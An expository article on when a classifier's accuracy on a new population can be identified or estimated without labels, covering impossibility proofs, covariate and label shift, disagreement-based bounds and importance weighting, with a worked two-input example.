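# When a classifier's accuracy can be known without labels: impossibility results and identifying assumptions

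## What is being estimated, and what can be observed?

A classifier is a rule that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant. Its accuracy is the probability that it gives the true class for an input drawn at random from some population. To estimate accuracy, developers take a sample from that population, find out the true class of each input (its label) and calculate the fraction the classifier gets right.

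That count holds for the population the sample came from. Many classifiers are then used on a different population, such as patients at another hospital or in the following year, where inputs are available but labels often are not. Researchers in performance estimation, also called label-free accuracy estimation, try to calculate accuracy on the second population using labelled data from the first and unlabelled inputs from the second. Whether this is possible depends on how the two populations are related, and much of the theory consists of assumptions about that relation and proofs of what follows from each.

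### Why the labels are missing

If labels from the new population are available, a classifier's accuracy there can be estimated from a random sample, without the theory. When accuracy is near 80%, 400 labelled inputs are enough to estimate it to within about four percentage points, 95% of the time. The difficulty is getting the labels. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology based on three workshops and 87 papers, lists missing labels among the obstacles to monitoring AI after release.

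Labels often become available only after a delay. Customers report fraudulent card charges days or weeks after the payment. Insurance claims take months to years to resolve, and clinical outcomes can take as long. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) gathers these figures from earlier work and calls the interval between a decision and its label the "blind period".

A simulation in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) illustrates how late labels can prevent a monitor from detecting a classifier's decline. The classifier worked on mental-health data, and an alarm was set to go off if its precision (the share of its positive calls that are correct) fell more than 5% below the baseline. The alarm went off shortly after the classifier began to degrade when labels were immediate, but never went off within the simulated period when they arrived a month late.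 This is largely because a month took up 18 of the simulation's 20 steps, but the same problem arises in any deployment where decisions cannot wait for the labels.

Other labels can be obtained, but they cost money. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, call fresh labels from the new population prohibitively expensive and slow to collect, especially if that population keeps changing. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, describe a hospital that wants to use a classifier for magnetic resonance images. Its scanner protocol differs from the one used for the training images, and it may have no expert to annotate its own images.

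Some labels never arrive. A bank that turns down a loan does not learn whether the applicant would have repaid it. Substitutes are sometimes available. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to extract diagnoses from radiology reports and compares them with an imaging classifier's output. But the extracted diagnoses also contain errors, so agreement with them is not the same as accuracy.

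### The setting

Write x for an input, y for its label and f(x) for the class that the classifier f gives to x. There are two populations, with the same list of classes. The source is the population with labelled data, and its law P_s(x, y) is the probability of each combination of input and label. The target is the population of deployment, with law P_t(x, y), and from it only the inputs x are available. The unknown is the target accuracy,

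A_t(f) = P_t(f(x) = y),

the probability that f gives the true label on an input drawn from the target. A label-free estimate is an estimate of A_t(f) computed from labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs only.

Two conditions are easy to overlook. First, the labelled source examples must not have been used to train f, because a classifier usually does better on its own training examples than on new ones. Second, f stays fixed, and the task is only to estimate how often it is right on the target. A large related literature, on domain adaptation, instead uses the same two kinds of data to build a better classifier for the target.

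Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, study classifiers that return a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. As here, the analyst observes the joint law of the source and the inputs of the target. They place this setting between one where the analyst has source labels but nothing from the target and one where the analyst can also obtain labels for some target inputs, which they call a target audit.

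Accuracy is an average, so it can hide poor performance on a rare class. Li and colleagues point out that when one class is very common, a classifier can come close to 100% accuracy by assigning every case to that class. A clinic may care more about sensitivity, the share of ill patients whom the classifier finds. Sensitivity in the target also depends on the unseen labels, so changing the metric does not remove the difficulty. The rest of the discussion uses accuracy because it has the simplest formulas.

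### Two ways to write the joint law

Any joint law of inputs and labels splits into two factors, in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y).

The first product multiplies the probability of each input by the probability of each label given that input. The second multiplies the probability of each label by the probability of each input given that label. Both follow from the rules of probability, so they hold for every population, regardless of what causes what in it.

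Target accuracy has a formula to match each product. With finitely many possible inputs,

A_t(f) = Σ_x P_t(x) · P_t(y = f(x) | x), and

A_t(f) = Σ_y P_t(y) · P_t(f(x) = y | y).

The first formula expresses accuracy as an average over inputs, weighting how often f's label is correct for each input by how common that input is. The second expresses it as an average over classes, weighting the share of each class that f labels correctly by how common that class is.

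Now compare the formulas with what is observable. A large enough collection of target inputs determines P_t(x), the first factor of the first product. It contains no labels, so P_t(y|x) stays out of sight. For the second product the position is more awkward, because the target inputs determine neither factor separately. They determine only the mixture

P_t(x) = Σ_y P_t(y) · P_t(x|y),

in which the class frequencies and the within-class distributions are already blended. Each formula for A_t(f) therefore contains at least one quantity that nobody has observed in the target.

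To make up for the missing labels, an analyst has to assume that some part of the source distribution still holds, and there are two classic assumptions. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the probability of each label given the input, P(y|x), stays the same. Under label shift, the class frequencies change, but the distribution of inputs within each class, P(x|y), stays the same. A clinic that begins to see older patients experiences covariate shift if the probability of disease given a particular scan is unchanged. An epidemic causes label shift if more people are ill but the distribution of symptoms among the ill, and among the healthy, is the same as before.

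These names are not used consistently in the literature. Tasche (2023) notes in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* that label shift is also called "prior probability shift", "target shift" or "global drift". *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) uses "covariate shift" more loosely, for a setting in which the list of classes stays the same. This is a far weaker condition than requiring P(y|x) to stay the same, because two populations can have the same classes even if every input belongs to a different class in each. The difference matters because methods for estimating performance without labels commonly rely on the stricter condition, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026).

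### Identification and estimation error

A label-free estimate can be wrong for two reasons. One is estimation error, which arises when the sample is too small and shrinks toward zero as the sample grows. If 42% of 10,000 target inputs are of a certain kind, that figure estimates the true share with a standard error of about half a percentage point. With a million inputs, the standard error falls to about a twentieth of a point.

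The other reason is that the observations may not determine the answer, however many there are. This is a failure of identification. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, credits the economist Tjalling Koopmans with the first formal separation of the two problems, in 1949. Koopmans supposed that the analyst knows the probability distribution of the observations exactly, which no finite sample provides, and asked what follows from it. Further sampling cannot resolve whatever remains unknown after that. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) describes identification as being about "what" can be learned from data and statistical inference as being about "how", and puts the first question before the second.

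Manski illustrates this with missing data. If a survey records an outcome for only some people, enlarging it adds missing outcomes as well as recorded ones, so the average over everybody stays uncertain unless we know something about why outcomes go missing. Label-free accuracy estimation is an extreme case of the same problem. If we pool the source and target into one population, labels are missing for all of the target and none of the source.

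Applied here, Koopmans's device means treating P_s(x, y) and P_t(x) as fully known, which is how Garg and colleagues, Tasche, and Han and colleagues all frame their theoretical results. The remaining question is which target laws are still possible. Call the collection of them the compatible set: all target laws that agree with the observations and with the assumptions made. In symbols, a candidate law Q(x, y) belongs to the compatible set if

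1. Σ_y Q(x, y) = P_t(x) for every input x, so that Q has the right inputs, and
2. the pair (P_s, Q) satisfies whatever the analyst has assumed about the relation between source and target.

Target accuracy is identifiable if f has the same accuracy under every law in the compatible set, even if those laws differ in other ways. This adapts Basse and Bojinov's definition, which covers any unknown quantity and any kind of observation. The definition applies to particular observations, so an assumption may identify the accuracy for one source and target but not for another pair.

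Assumptions enter through the second condition. If the analyst assumes nothing, this condition drops out, and the set contains a law for every possible way of labeling the target inputs. Each assumption removes some of those laws. In the best case, the remaining laws all give f the same accuracy. In an intermediate case, called partial identification, they give different accuracies but rule some values out, and the analyst can report a lower and an upper bound. *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) adds that bounds are sharp if they are the tightest that the observations and assumptions allow, and that the possible accuracies need not fill the interval between the bounds. For example, an analyst who assumes that either covariate shift or label shift has occurred, but does not know which, may be left with two possible accuracies and none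 in between.

If the margin in a figure such as "82%, plus or minus one" comes from resampling the data, it covers only estimation error. The margin can be very narrow even if the assumption behind the figure is false.

### The running example

We will use a small example throughout, with two possible inputs, a and b, and two classes, 0 and 1. The classifier f predicts f(a) = 0 and f(b) = 1. In a clinic, a could be a scan without a shadow, b a scan with one, and class 1 the disease.

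In the source the two classes are equally common. Of the members of class 0, 90% show input a; of the members of class 1, 30% do. Multiplying class frequency by within-class frequency (0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the first cell, and so on) gives the joint law:

| Source | Class 0 | Class 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input a | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Input b | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

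The classifier is correct when input a has class 0 and when input b has class 1, so its source accuracy is 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.80. Both formulas give this value. Conditioning on the input gives 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.875 = 0.80, because 75% of the a's belong to class 0 and 87.5% of the b's belong to class 1. Conditioning on the class gives 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.80, because f classifies 90% of class 0 and 70% of class 1 correctly.

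Then the classifier moves to the target. Input a now makes up 42% of what comes in, and input b 58%. Take these shares as exact, so that estimation error plays no part. Write u for the unknown probability of the cell "a with class 0" and v for that of "b with class 1". The target table then looks like this:

| Target | Class 0 | Class 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input a | u | 0.42 − u | 0.42 |
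| Input b | 0.58 − v | v | 0.58 |
| Total | unknown | unknown | 1.00 |

The target inputs give only the row totals. Target accuracy is u + v, the sum of two unobserved cells. The classifier was right 80% of the time in the source. The share of a's has since fallen from 60% to 42%, and we want to know the classifier's current accuracy.

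## Why can unlabelled data alone not reveal accuracy?

In the running example, any u from 0 to 0.42 and any v from 0 to 0.58 fit the row totals, so the target accuracy u + v could be anything from 0 to 1. Two cases are enough to prove that the same holds for every classifier and every target population if the analyst assumes nothing about how the target relates to the source.

### Two worlds with the same data

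Fix the source law P_s(x, y), the distribution of target inputs P_t(x) and the classifier f. In world 1, the true label of every target input is f(x). In world 2, the true label is never f(x). With two classes it is then always the opposite class, and with more classes any rule for picking a wrong one will do. In the running example, the two worlds look like this:

| | a, class 0 | a, class 1 | b, class 0 | b, class 1 | Accuracy of f |
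|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 | 1 |
| World 2 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |

The labelled examples come from P_s and the unlabelled ones from P_t(x), and both distributions are the same in the two worlds. Any estimate T computed from these data therefore has the same distribution in both worlds, even if computing it uses random numbers.

Whatever value T takes, its distances from 1 and from 0 add up to at least 1. Taking expectations gives

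E|T − 1| + E|T − 0| ≥ 1.

The first and second terms are the expected absolute errors in world 1 and world 2, respectively. At least one of them must be 1/2 or more, so no estimator can guarantee an expected error below 1/2. Always guessing 1/2 achieves this bound without using the data, because accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so the guess is never off by more than 1/2.

Collecting more source labels or target inputs would not help, because it would only give more precise estimates of what is the same in both worlds. Accuracy can also change when the distribution of inputs does not. If the share of a's had stayed at 60%, every a and every b could still have switched class. Garg and colleagues describe testing for a change in the inputs as possible but difficult, and a test that finds no change gives no guarantee about accuracy.

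The same problem arises when a procedure reports an interval instead of a single number. Suppose the interval contains the true accuracy at least 95% of the time in every possible world. Then it contains 1 at least 95% of the time in world 1, and 0 at least 95% of the time in world 2. Since the interval has the same distribution in both worlds, it contains both 0 and 1 at least 90% of the time, and whenever it does, it is the whole range from 0 to 1.

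It is reasonable to believe that a classifier that was right on 80% of the source is unlikely to be wrong on every target input, as it is in world 2. But this belief is about how the two populations are related, and the target inputs provide no evidence for it. An analyst who considers world 1 nine times as probable as world 2 before seeing the inputs should still do so afterwards, because the inputs are equally likely in both worlds.

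The same argument applies to less extreme worlds. If the analyst cannot rule out either an accuracy of 0.80 or one of 0.60, any estimate has a worst-case expected error of at least 0.10, half the difference between the two. To guarantee a small error, the analyst needs an assumption that restricts the possible accuracies to a narrow range.

### What identifies the accuracy of every classifier

Garg and colleagues show what such an assumption must establish for a method to work with any classifier. In their Proposition 1, the analyst may restrict the relation between source and target, but not the classifier. Target accuracy is then identifiable for every classifier if and only if P_t(y|x) is identifiable, meaning that all laws in the compatible set give the same label probabilities for the inputs that occur in the target.

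Knowing P_t(y|x) is enough to compute the accuracy of any classifier f, because every term in the formula A_t(f) = Σ_x P_t(x) · P_t(y = f(x) | x) is then known.

For the other direction, suppose the compatible set contains two laws, Q and Q′, that disagree about P_t(y|x) on some inputs that occur in the target. Garg and colleagues take the case of two classes and construct a classifier g whose accuracy differs between the two laws:

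1. Where class 1 is more probable under Q than under Q′, g predicts 0.
2. Where class 1 is less probable under Q than under Q′, g predicts 1.
3. Where the probabilities are equal, g may predict either class.

So wherever the laws differ, g predicts the class that is more probable under Q′ than under Q. Its accuracy under Q′ exceeds its accuracy under Q by

Σ_x P_t(x) · |Q(1|x) − Q′(1|x)|.

No term of this sum is negative and at least one is positive, so g has different accuracies under two laws that the analyst cannot tell apart. Its accuracy is therefore not identifiable. The construction extends to more than two classes if g predicts the class k for which Q′(k|x) − Q(k|x) is largest. These differences sum to zero over the classes, so the largest is positive wherever the laws differ.

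Here are two candidate laws for the running example. Both have the right input shares, 0.42 and 0.58.

| | a, class 0 | a, class 1 | b, class 0 | b, class 1 | Accuracy of f | Accuracy of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Q′ | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

The probability of class 1 is about 24% under Q and 48% under Q′ for input a, and about 79% and 97% for input b. The classifier g predicts class 1 for every input, so its accuracy equals the share of class 1 in the target. That accuracy is 0.56 under Q and 0.76 under Q′, and each input contributes 0.10 to the difference.

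The running example's classifier f has accuracy 0.78 under both Q and Q′. If these were the only compatible laws, the accuracy of f would be identifiable even though P_t(y|x) is not. This is why the proposition is stated for every classifier. It rules out a method that works for arbitrary classifiers under an assumption too weak to determine P_t(y|x), but the accuracy of one fixed classifier can be identifiable under such an assumption.

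In their abstract, Garg and colleagues describe identifying accuracy as "just as hard as identifying the optimal predictor". This matches the proposition if "optimal predictor" means the label probabilities themselves. If it means the most accurate rule, identifying every classifier's accuracy is harder. In the table, f is the most accurate rule under both laws, so an analyst could know that f is best and still not know the accuracy of g. Even finding the best classifier from such data is impossible without further assumptions. Garg and colleagues credit this result to Ben-David and colleagues (2010), among others.

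It follows that no single method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of shift. If two shifts have the same P_s(x, y) and P_t(x) but f has a different accuracy under each, a method that is right about one must be wrong about the other. Garg and colleagues accept that this limit applies to their own method, which uses the classifier's confidence scores. Every label-free estimate relies on some assumption about the shift or the classifier, stated or not.

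### The same problem for prediction sets

Han and colleagues prove a similar result for classifiers that return sets of labels. They require that, for every class c, the set contain c with probability at least 1 − α among inputs whose true label is c. A rule that always returns every label meets this requirement without any data but is useless, so the question is how small the sets can be.

Han and colleagues' Proposition 2, like the two-worlds argument, places no restriction on P_t(y|x). A fixed score measures how badly each class fits each input, and the usual rule includes a class in the prediction set when its score is below a threshold. Han and colleagues choose a class c and two regions of inputs, A and B, such that c fits much worse on A than on B. They construct two target distributions that assign c in the same way on B. On A, every input belongs to c under the first distribution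 and none does under the second. The first distribution requires a higher threshold for c, but the observations are the same under both.

In the running example, let A be input a, B be input b and c be class 1, with α = 0.1. Under both laws, the cell "b with class 1" has probability 0.28. Under the first law, every a also belongs to class 1, so the class has total probability 0.42 + 0.28 = 0.70. A valid rule may omit class 1 for at most a tenth of that, or 0.07, so it must include class 1 for at least 0.35 of the 0.42 probability of a. Under the second law, no a belongs to class 1, but the rule cannot distinguish the two laws and includes the label just as often. Its sets therefore contain, on average, at least 0.35 more labels per input than those of the best rule for the second law.

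The bound covers any rule based on the same observations, including randomised rules and those that use no threshold, but it is a worst-case result over unrestricted shifts. Han and colleagues point out that it does not exclude guarantees under covariate shift, label shift or another assumption that links source and target. It also does not imply that methods which adjust their sets using unlabelled inputs fail on every actual shift.

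### Labels that the model may have trained on

Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, proves an impossibility result for a setting without shift. The evaluator has labelled examples from the population of interest, but the developer may have trained the model on them, so the earlier condition that labelled examples must be new to the classifier may not hold. This is a practical concern for models trained on much of the internet, since their training data may include public test sets.

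In the basic version of the problem, the evaluator sees n labelled examples and the model's output on each, and nothing else about the model. The developer can choose any model, including one designed around those examples. The evaluator's estimate must be close to the model's true accuracy in expectation, whichever model the developer picks.

Talwar's proof compares two models instead of two labellings. Both models are right on U, the set of inputs that appear in k drawn labelled examples. Outside U, one model is always right and the other is always wrong. The evaluator sees identical outputs on U, but the models' accuracies differ by the probability that a new input falls outside U. By the same reasoning as before, the worst-case error is at least half that probability. With 10,000 examples from a population of a million equally common inputs, a new input has at least a 99% chance of falling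 outside U, so the error can reach 0.495.

Evaluation can therefore succeed only if a small set of inputs carries nearly all of the probability. If k examples allow an expected error of e(k), then some set of at most k inputs carries all but 2e(k) of the probability. Talwar calls distributions that concentrate in this way "amenable" and also proves the converse. If k inputs carry all but a share γ of the probability, an evaluator can estimate accuracy to within 3α + γ (α is now the desired precision) from roughly k/α² examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the examples are new, about 1/α² are enough for any distribution. The extra factor of k arises because a model can err on exactly the inputs that are under-represented in the sample.

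In some real distributions, a small number of items account for most occurrences. Talwar reports that in a collection of 4.2 billion word occurrences from Reddit, 1,000 words account for nearly three quarters of the total and 10,000 words for nearly 93%. A model that converts text to speech one word at a time could be evaluated on the common words even if it had memorised them, because it will mostly have to pronounce those words. Whole sentences or photographs rarely repeat exactly, so this reasoning would not apply to them directly.

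Talwar also considers an evaluator who can draw new unlabelled inputs and run the model on them. If the labelled examples leave more than one possible labelling rule, no number of extra inputs brings the evaluator's error to zero. The developer could release, as the model, a randomly chosen rule that fits the labelled examples. The model is perfect if that rule is the true one, but its outputs on unlabelled inputs do not show whether it is. The extra inputs can help when the evaluator knows that the true rule belongs to a restricted family and has enough labels to single it out.

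The proofs are alike, but the two problems have different solutions. Talwar's problem is solvable when there are few distinct inputs, because the evaluator eventually sees a correct label for nearly every input that matters. Having few inputs doesn't help an analyst facing a shift. The running example has only two, and its target accuracy can be anything from 0 to 1, because the labels of both may have changed since the source data were collected.

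### What disagreement between models reveals

We can learn a few facts about target accuracy by running two or more models on the same target inputs and comparing their outputs, without assuming anything about the shift.

Suppose a company wants to replace a deployed model f with an updated version g. On inputs where the two agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so these inputs contribute nothing to the difference in accuracy. The difference can come only from the inputs where they disagree:

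|A_t(f) − A_t(g)| ≤ P_t(f(x) ≠ g(x)).

The right-hand side is the disagreement rate, which the analyst can estimate without labels. In *Pay Only for Disagreement*, Balachandran (2026) calls this bound elementary and traces the idea of comparing classifiers by their disagreement to Madani and colleagues (2004) and Kääriäinen (2005). Balachandran uses it to approve model updates. If the new version disagrees with the old on 1% of inputs, accuracy has fallen by at most one percentage point. In replayed audits, this method could approve 56% of harmless updates without labels, after allowing for sampling error in the disagreement rate. But the bound limits only the difference in accuracy between the models. If the old model's accuracy has dropped to 40%, a new version that closely agrees with it will still pass.

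Disagreement between two models also implies error, because at most one of them is right when they label an input differently. Their error rates therefore add up to at least the disagreement rate, so at least one model has an error rate of half that or more. If they disagree on 30% of inputs, at least one of them is wrong on at least 15%.

This still does not restrict the accuracy of either model alone. With two classes and 30% disagreement, f could be right on every input and g on 70% of them, or f could be wrong on every input and g right on 30%. In the running example, a classifier that always predicts class 1 disagrees with f on every a, so one of the two must err on at least 21% of the target. But anyone can construct a classifier that disagrees with f, so its existence is not evidence against f.

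With more than two models, only the members of one agreeing group can be right on each input. The models' average accuracy is therefore at most the share of models in the largest group, averaged over inputs. Suppose three models all agree on 70% of inputs, split two to one on 20% and give three different labels on 10%. Their average accuracy is at most 0.70 + 0.20 × 2/3 + 0.10 × 1/3, or about 87%, so at least one model has an accuracy no higher than that.

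Corrada-Emmanuel has developed checks of this kind into a systematic method, starting with two-class problems in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024). The method lists every combination of results that is arithmetically consistent with the models' answers on a finite test. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) illustrates it with a single classifier that assigns 4 of 10 items to class 0 and 6 to class 1. A result consists of three numbers: how many items belong to class 0, how many of those the classifier got right, and how many class 1 items it got right.

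Before a classifier's answers on 10 items from two classes are known, there are 286 possible combinations of class sizes and correct answers in each class. The observed answers, which assign 6 items to class 1, leave only 35. For example, they exclude the combination in which 7 items belong to class 0, 3 of those are classified correctly, and 1 item of class 1 is classified correctly. If only 1 of the 6 items assigned to class 1 is correct, the other 5 belong to class 0, and together with the 3 correct ones that makes 8, not 7. The 35 remaining combinations still include every total score from 0 to 10, so one classifier's answers do not rule out any overall accuracy.

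With two or more classifiers, the method can serve as an alarm. The user sets a minimum accuracy that every classifier should exceed on every class, and the alarm goes off if no possible answer key would put them all above it. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) proposes this for language models that grade the output of other models. Such an alarm cannot go off falsely if the test has correct answers and the calculation is right, but it does not identify which grader falls short.

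Both 2025 papers apply the alarm to 25 pairs of answers written by language models. Two graders marked each pair as "first better", "second better" or "tie". One grader used these marks 5, 10 and 10 times, and the other used them 4, 18 and 3 times. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that these tallies set off the alarm for any required accuracy above 46%.

The tallies do not support a threshold that low. Suppose the correct marks are 6 "first", 15 "second" and 4 "tie". The grader with tallies 5, 10 and 10 could be right on 5 of the 6, 10 of the 15 and all 4 ties, and the other grader could be right on 4 of the 6, all 15 and 3 of the 4 ties. Both would then reach at least two thirds on every mark. For both to exceed two thirds on every mark, there could be at most 5 correct marks of "first", 14 of "second" and 4 of "tie", which covers only 23 of the 25 pairs. These tallies should therefore set off the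 alarm only when the required accuracy is two thirds or higher. The method is sound, but this example is weaker evidence of its usefulness than the papers suggest.

Comparing tallies also misses some disagreements. Two graders might each mark ten pairs "first better" and ten "tie", but never give the same pair the same mark. Their tallies are identical, so the alarm described above would not go off. Comparing their marks pair by pair shows that they disagree on every pair, so at least one grader is wrong at least half the time.

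When the models agree on every input, even comparing their predictions input by input does not rule out any level of accuracy. They may always all be right or always all be wrong, as in worlds 1 and 2.

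## Is covariate shift enough to recover accuracy?

Under covariate shift, P_t(y|x) equals P_s(y|x), which the labelled source data determine. An analyst who knows P_t(y|x) can compute any classifier's target accuracy, so the assumption identifies accuracy as long as every kind of input in the target also occurs in the source. Even then, estimating that accuracy from a sample of realistic size can be impossible.

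### The weighting formula

Start from the first formula for target accuracy and put the source's label probabilities in place of the unknown ones:

A_t(f) = Σ_x P_t(x) · P_t(y = f(x) | x) = Σ_x P_t(x) · P_s(y = f(x) | x).

Now define the importance weight of an input as w(x) = P_t(x)/P_s(x), which says how much more common the input is in the target than in the source. Since P_t(x) = P_s(x) · w(x),

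A_t(f) = Σ_x P_s(x) · w(x) · P_s(y = f(x) | x) = E_s[w(x) · 1{f(x) = y}].

Here 1{f(x) = y} equals 1 when the classifier is right and 0 when it is wrong, and E_s is the average over the source. The analyst scores f on labelled source examples and weights each one by w(x).

In the running example, the share of a's falls from 0.60 to 0.42, so each a has weight 0.7. The share of b's rises from 0.40 to 0.58, so each b has weight 1.45. The cells where f is right have source probabilities 0.45 and 0.35, which gives

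A_t(f) = 0.7 × 0.45 + 1.45 × 0.35 = 0.315 + 0.5075 = 0.8225.

Accuracy has gone up slightly because f is more reliable on b's, which have become more common. This result depends on the assumed type of shift, since assuming label shift gives an accuracy of 0.74 from the same observations.

Medical statisticians derived the same result for clinical prediction models. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) proves it for any measure that averages a loss over cases, including accuracy, and the proof holds even if the model is poor. The paper calls a variable a "prediction error modifier" if the model's error varies with it. Under covariate shift, only a change in the distribution of such variables can change accuracy. For example, if f were right on 80% of a's and 80% of b's, its accuracy would be 80% for any mix of the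 two.

Steingrimsson and colleagues also ran a simulation in which errors grew with the single input variable and the target contained more large values of that variable. The model's mean squared error was 22.5 in the source and 45.8 in the target. The weighted source estimate averaged 45.8 over 10,000 runs. The simulation satisfied all the assumptions by design, so it confirms the formula but doesn't show how often the formula holds in real populations.

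### Inputs that the source does not contain

The result needs overlap because both the weight P_t(x)/P_s(x) and P_s(y|x) are undefined for any input whose source probability is zero. Garg and colleagues include overlap in their definition of covariate shift, while other authors treat it as an extra condition.

Suppose a tenth of the target inputs are of a third kind, c, that never occurs in the source. If a and b keep their relative shares, they contribute 0.9 × 0.8225, or about 0.74, to accuracy. The c's can contribute anything from 0 to 0.10, so accuracy lies between 0.74 and 0.84. In general, the interval is as wide as the share of target inputs of kinds that never occur in the source.

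That share can be 100% even when the two populations look almost the same. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with twelve equally spaced points on a line, numbered 0 to 11. The source consists of the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the target consists of the even-numbered points, all with label 1. The available classifiers are thresholds, which predict 1 to the left of some cut and 0 to the right.

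Covariate shift holds formally because no point belongs to both populations, so no point's label probability can differ between them. The source and target inputs are also hard to tell apart with a threshold classifier, because odd and even points alternate and the shares of source and target points in any interval differ by at most one sixth. But a cut to the left of point 1 classifies every source point correctly and at least five of the six target points incorrectly. With more points on the same line, its target error approaches 100%. A cut between points 10 and 11 would classify every target point correctly, but the source labels give no reason to choose it.

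An analyst estimating accuracy would also be misled. The true weight of every source point is zero, but smoothing the two distributions before comparing them would make them nearly equal. Every source point would then get a weight near 1, and the estimated accuracy would be near 100%.

Ben-David and colleagues prove two theorems with constructions of this kind:

1. Covariate shift is not enough for learning, even if some available classifier has a small total error on source and target.
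2. Covariate shift is not enough for learning, even if the two input distributions are nearly indistinguishable to the available classifiers.

In both cases, for every learning algorithm and all sample sizes, some labelling rule makes the algorithm's classifier wrong on at least half of the target with probability at least one half. The proofs use two labelling rules that agree on every source input and give opposite labels to every target input, so any classifier's target errors under the two rules add up to 1. Similar inputs and a jointly good classifier together suffice, even without covariate shift.

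The theorems concern learning a classifier, whereas accuracy estimation starts with a fixed one, but the pair of labelling rules is a problem for both tasks. If f has accuracy A under one rule, it has accuracy 1 − A under the other, and the observations are the same. By the two-worlds argument, no estimator can guarantee an expected error below |A − 1/2|. However, an impossibility result for learning does not always rule out estimating accuracy. If these two rules are the only possibilities and f has accuracy 1/2 under both, the analyst knows its accuracy exactly, although no algorithm can be sure of finding a better classifier.

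Missing overlap does less harm if the analyst knows something about the labelling rule. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, place the inputs on a circle and assume that a straight line through the centre separates the two classes. The source covers a quarter of the circle. If the target covers the opposite quarter, the two share no inputs, but opposite points have opposite labels, so the source labels determine the target labels and therefore every classifier's accuracy on the target. If the target covers a neighbouring quarter and all source points have the same label, the line could cross the target anywhere, and a classifier that gives the whole target one label could have any accuracy from 0 to 1.

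Dong and colleagues measure how hard learning is on average over the possible rules. The best learner has an expected error of zero for the opposite quarter and 12.5% for the neighbouring one. Some standard distances between the input distributions do not reflect this difference, and the Wasserstein distance ranks the opposite quarter as harder because it is farther away. The HΔH divergence, which compares how often pairs of the available classifiers disagree in each population, ranks the two cases correctly.

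Another of their examples shows how knowing something about the true rule can narrow the interval of possible accuracies. The target is uniform from −1 to 1, and the source covers −2 to 2 except for a gap between −0.5 and 0.5. Source labels are 0 below the gap and 1 above it. A classifier with its threshold at 0 could be wrong on the half of the target that falls in the gap. If the analyst knows that the true rule also has a single threshold, that threshold must lie in the gap, and the classifier is wrong on at most a quarter of the target.

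### Why an identifiable accuracy may be impossible to estimate

Ben-David and colleagues note that giving the missing points a very small source probability would restore overlap, but the learner would still fail. Suppose the even points in the twelve-point example together make up 0.1% of the source. Target accuracy is then identifiable, because unlimited source data would reveal the label of every point. But each even point has a weight of 1,000, and a sample of 1,000 labelled source examples has a 37% chance of containing no even points.

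The effective sample size measures this loss of precision. Write c for 1{f(x) = y} and A for the target accuracy. If the estimator divides the weighted count of correct answers by the sum of the weights, its variance in large samples is about E_s[w² · (c − A)²]/n. When correctness is unrelated to the weights, this equals A(1 − A) · E_s[w²]/n. A sample of m labelled target inputs would give a variance of A(1 − A)/m. The two match when

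m = n / E_s[w²].

The weights average 1 over the source, so E_s[w²] is at least 1 and equals 1 only when all weights are equal. In the running example, E_s[w²] = 0.60 × 0.7² + 0.40 × 1.45² = 1.135, so n source labels are as informative as about 0.88n target labels, a small loss. The exact variance gives an even smaller loss, corresponding to about 0.97n, because f is more reliable on the input with the larger weight.

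The loss can grow exponentially with the number of input variables. Suppose the d input variables are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and each has mean 0 in the source and 1 in the target. Then w(x) = exp(x₁ + … + x_d − d/2), and E_s[w²] = e^d.

| Number of variables | E_s[w²] | Target labels that 100,000 source labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 36,788 |
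| 2 | 7.4 | 13,534 |
| 5 | 148 | 674 |
| 10 | 22,026 | about 5 |

Overlap holds in every row, because a normal distribution gives some probability to every region. With ten variables, though, half of the target falls in a region that contains only about 0.08% of the source. Of 100,000 labelled source examples, about 80 fall in that region, and their weights are very unequal.

Images and texts have far more than ten variables. According to *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019), the source typically does not cover the target in high-dimensional problems, which makes weighting inapplicable. In *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Maia Polo and Vicente (2020) recommend reducing the number of variables before computing weights, because this can raise the effective sample size.

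To estimate accuracy, the analyst needs to weight only by the prediction error modifiers, the variables that f's chance of being right depends on. If only one of the ten variables is a modifier, weighting by it alone makes an estimate from 100,000 source labels about as precise as one from 37,000 target labels, instead of 5. The analyst can use labelled source data to check whether accuracy varies with the other nine, but the data provide little evidence about regions with few source examples. Dropping a variable that does matter makes the estimate more precise but also biased.

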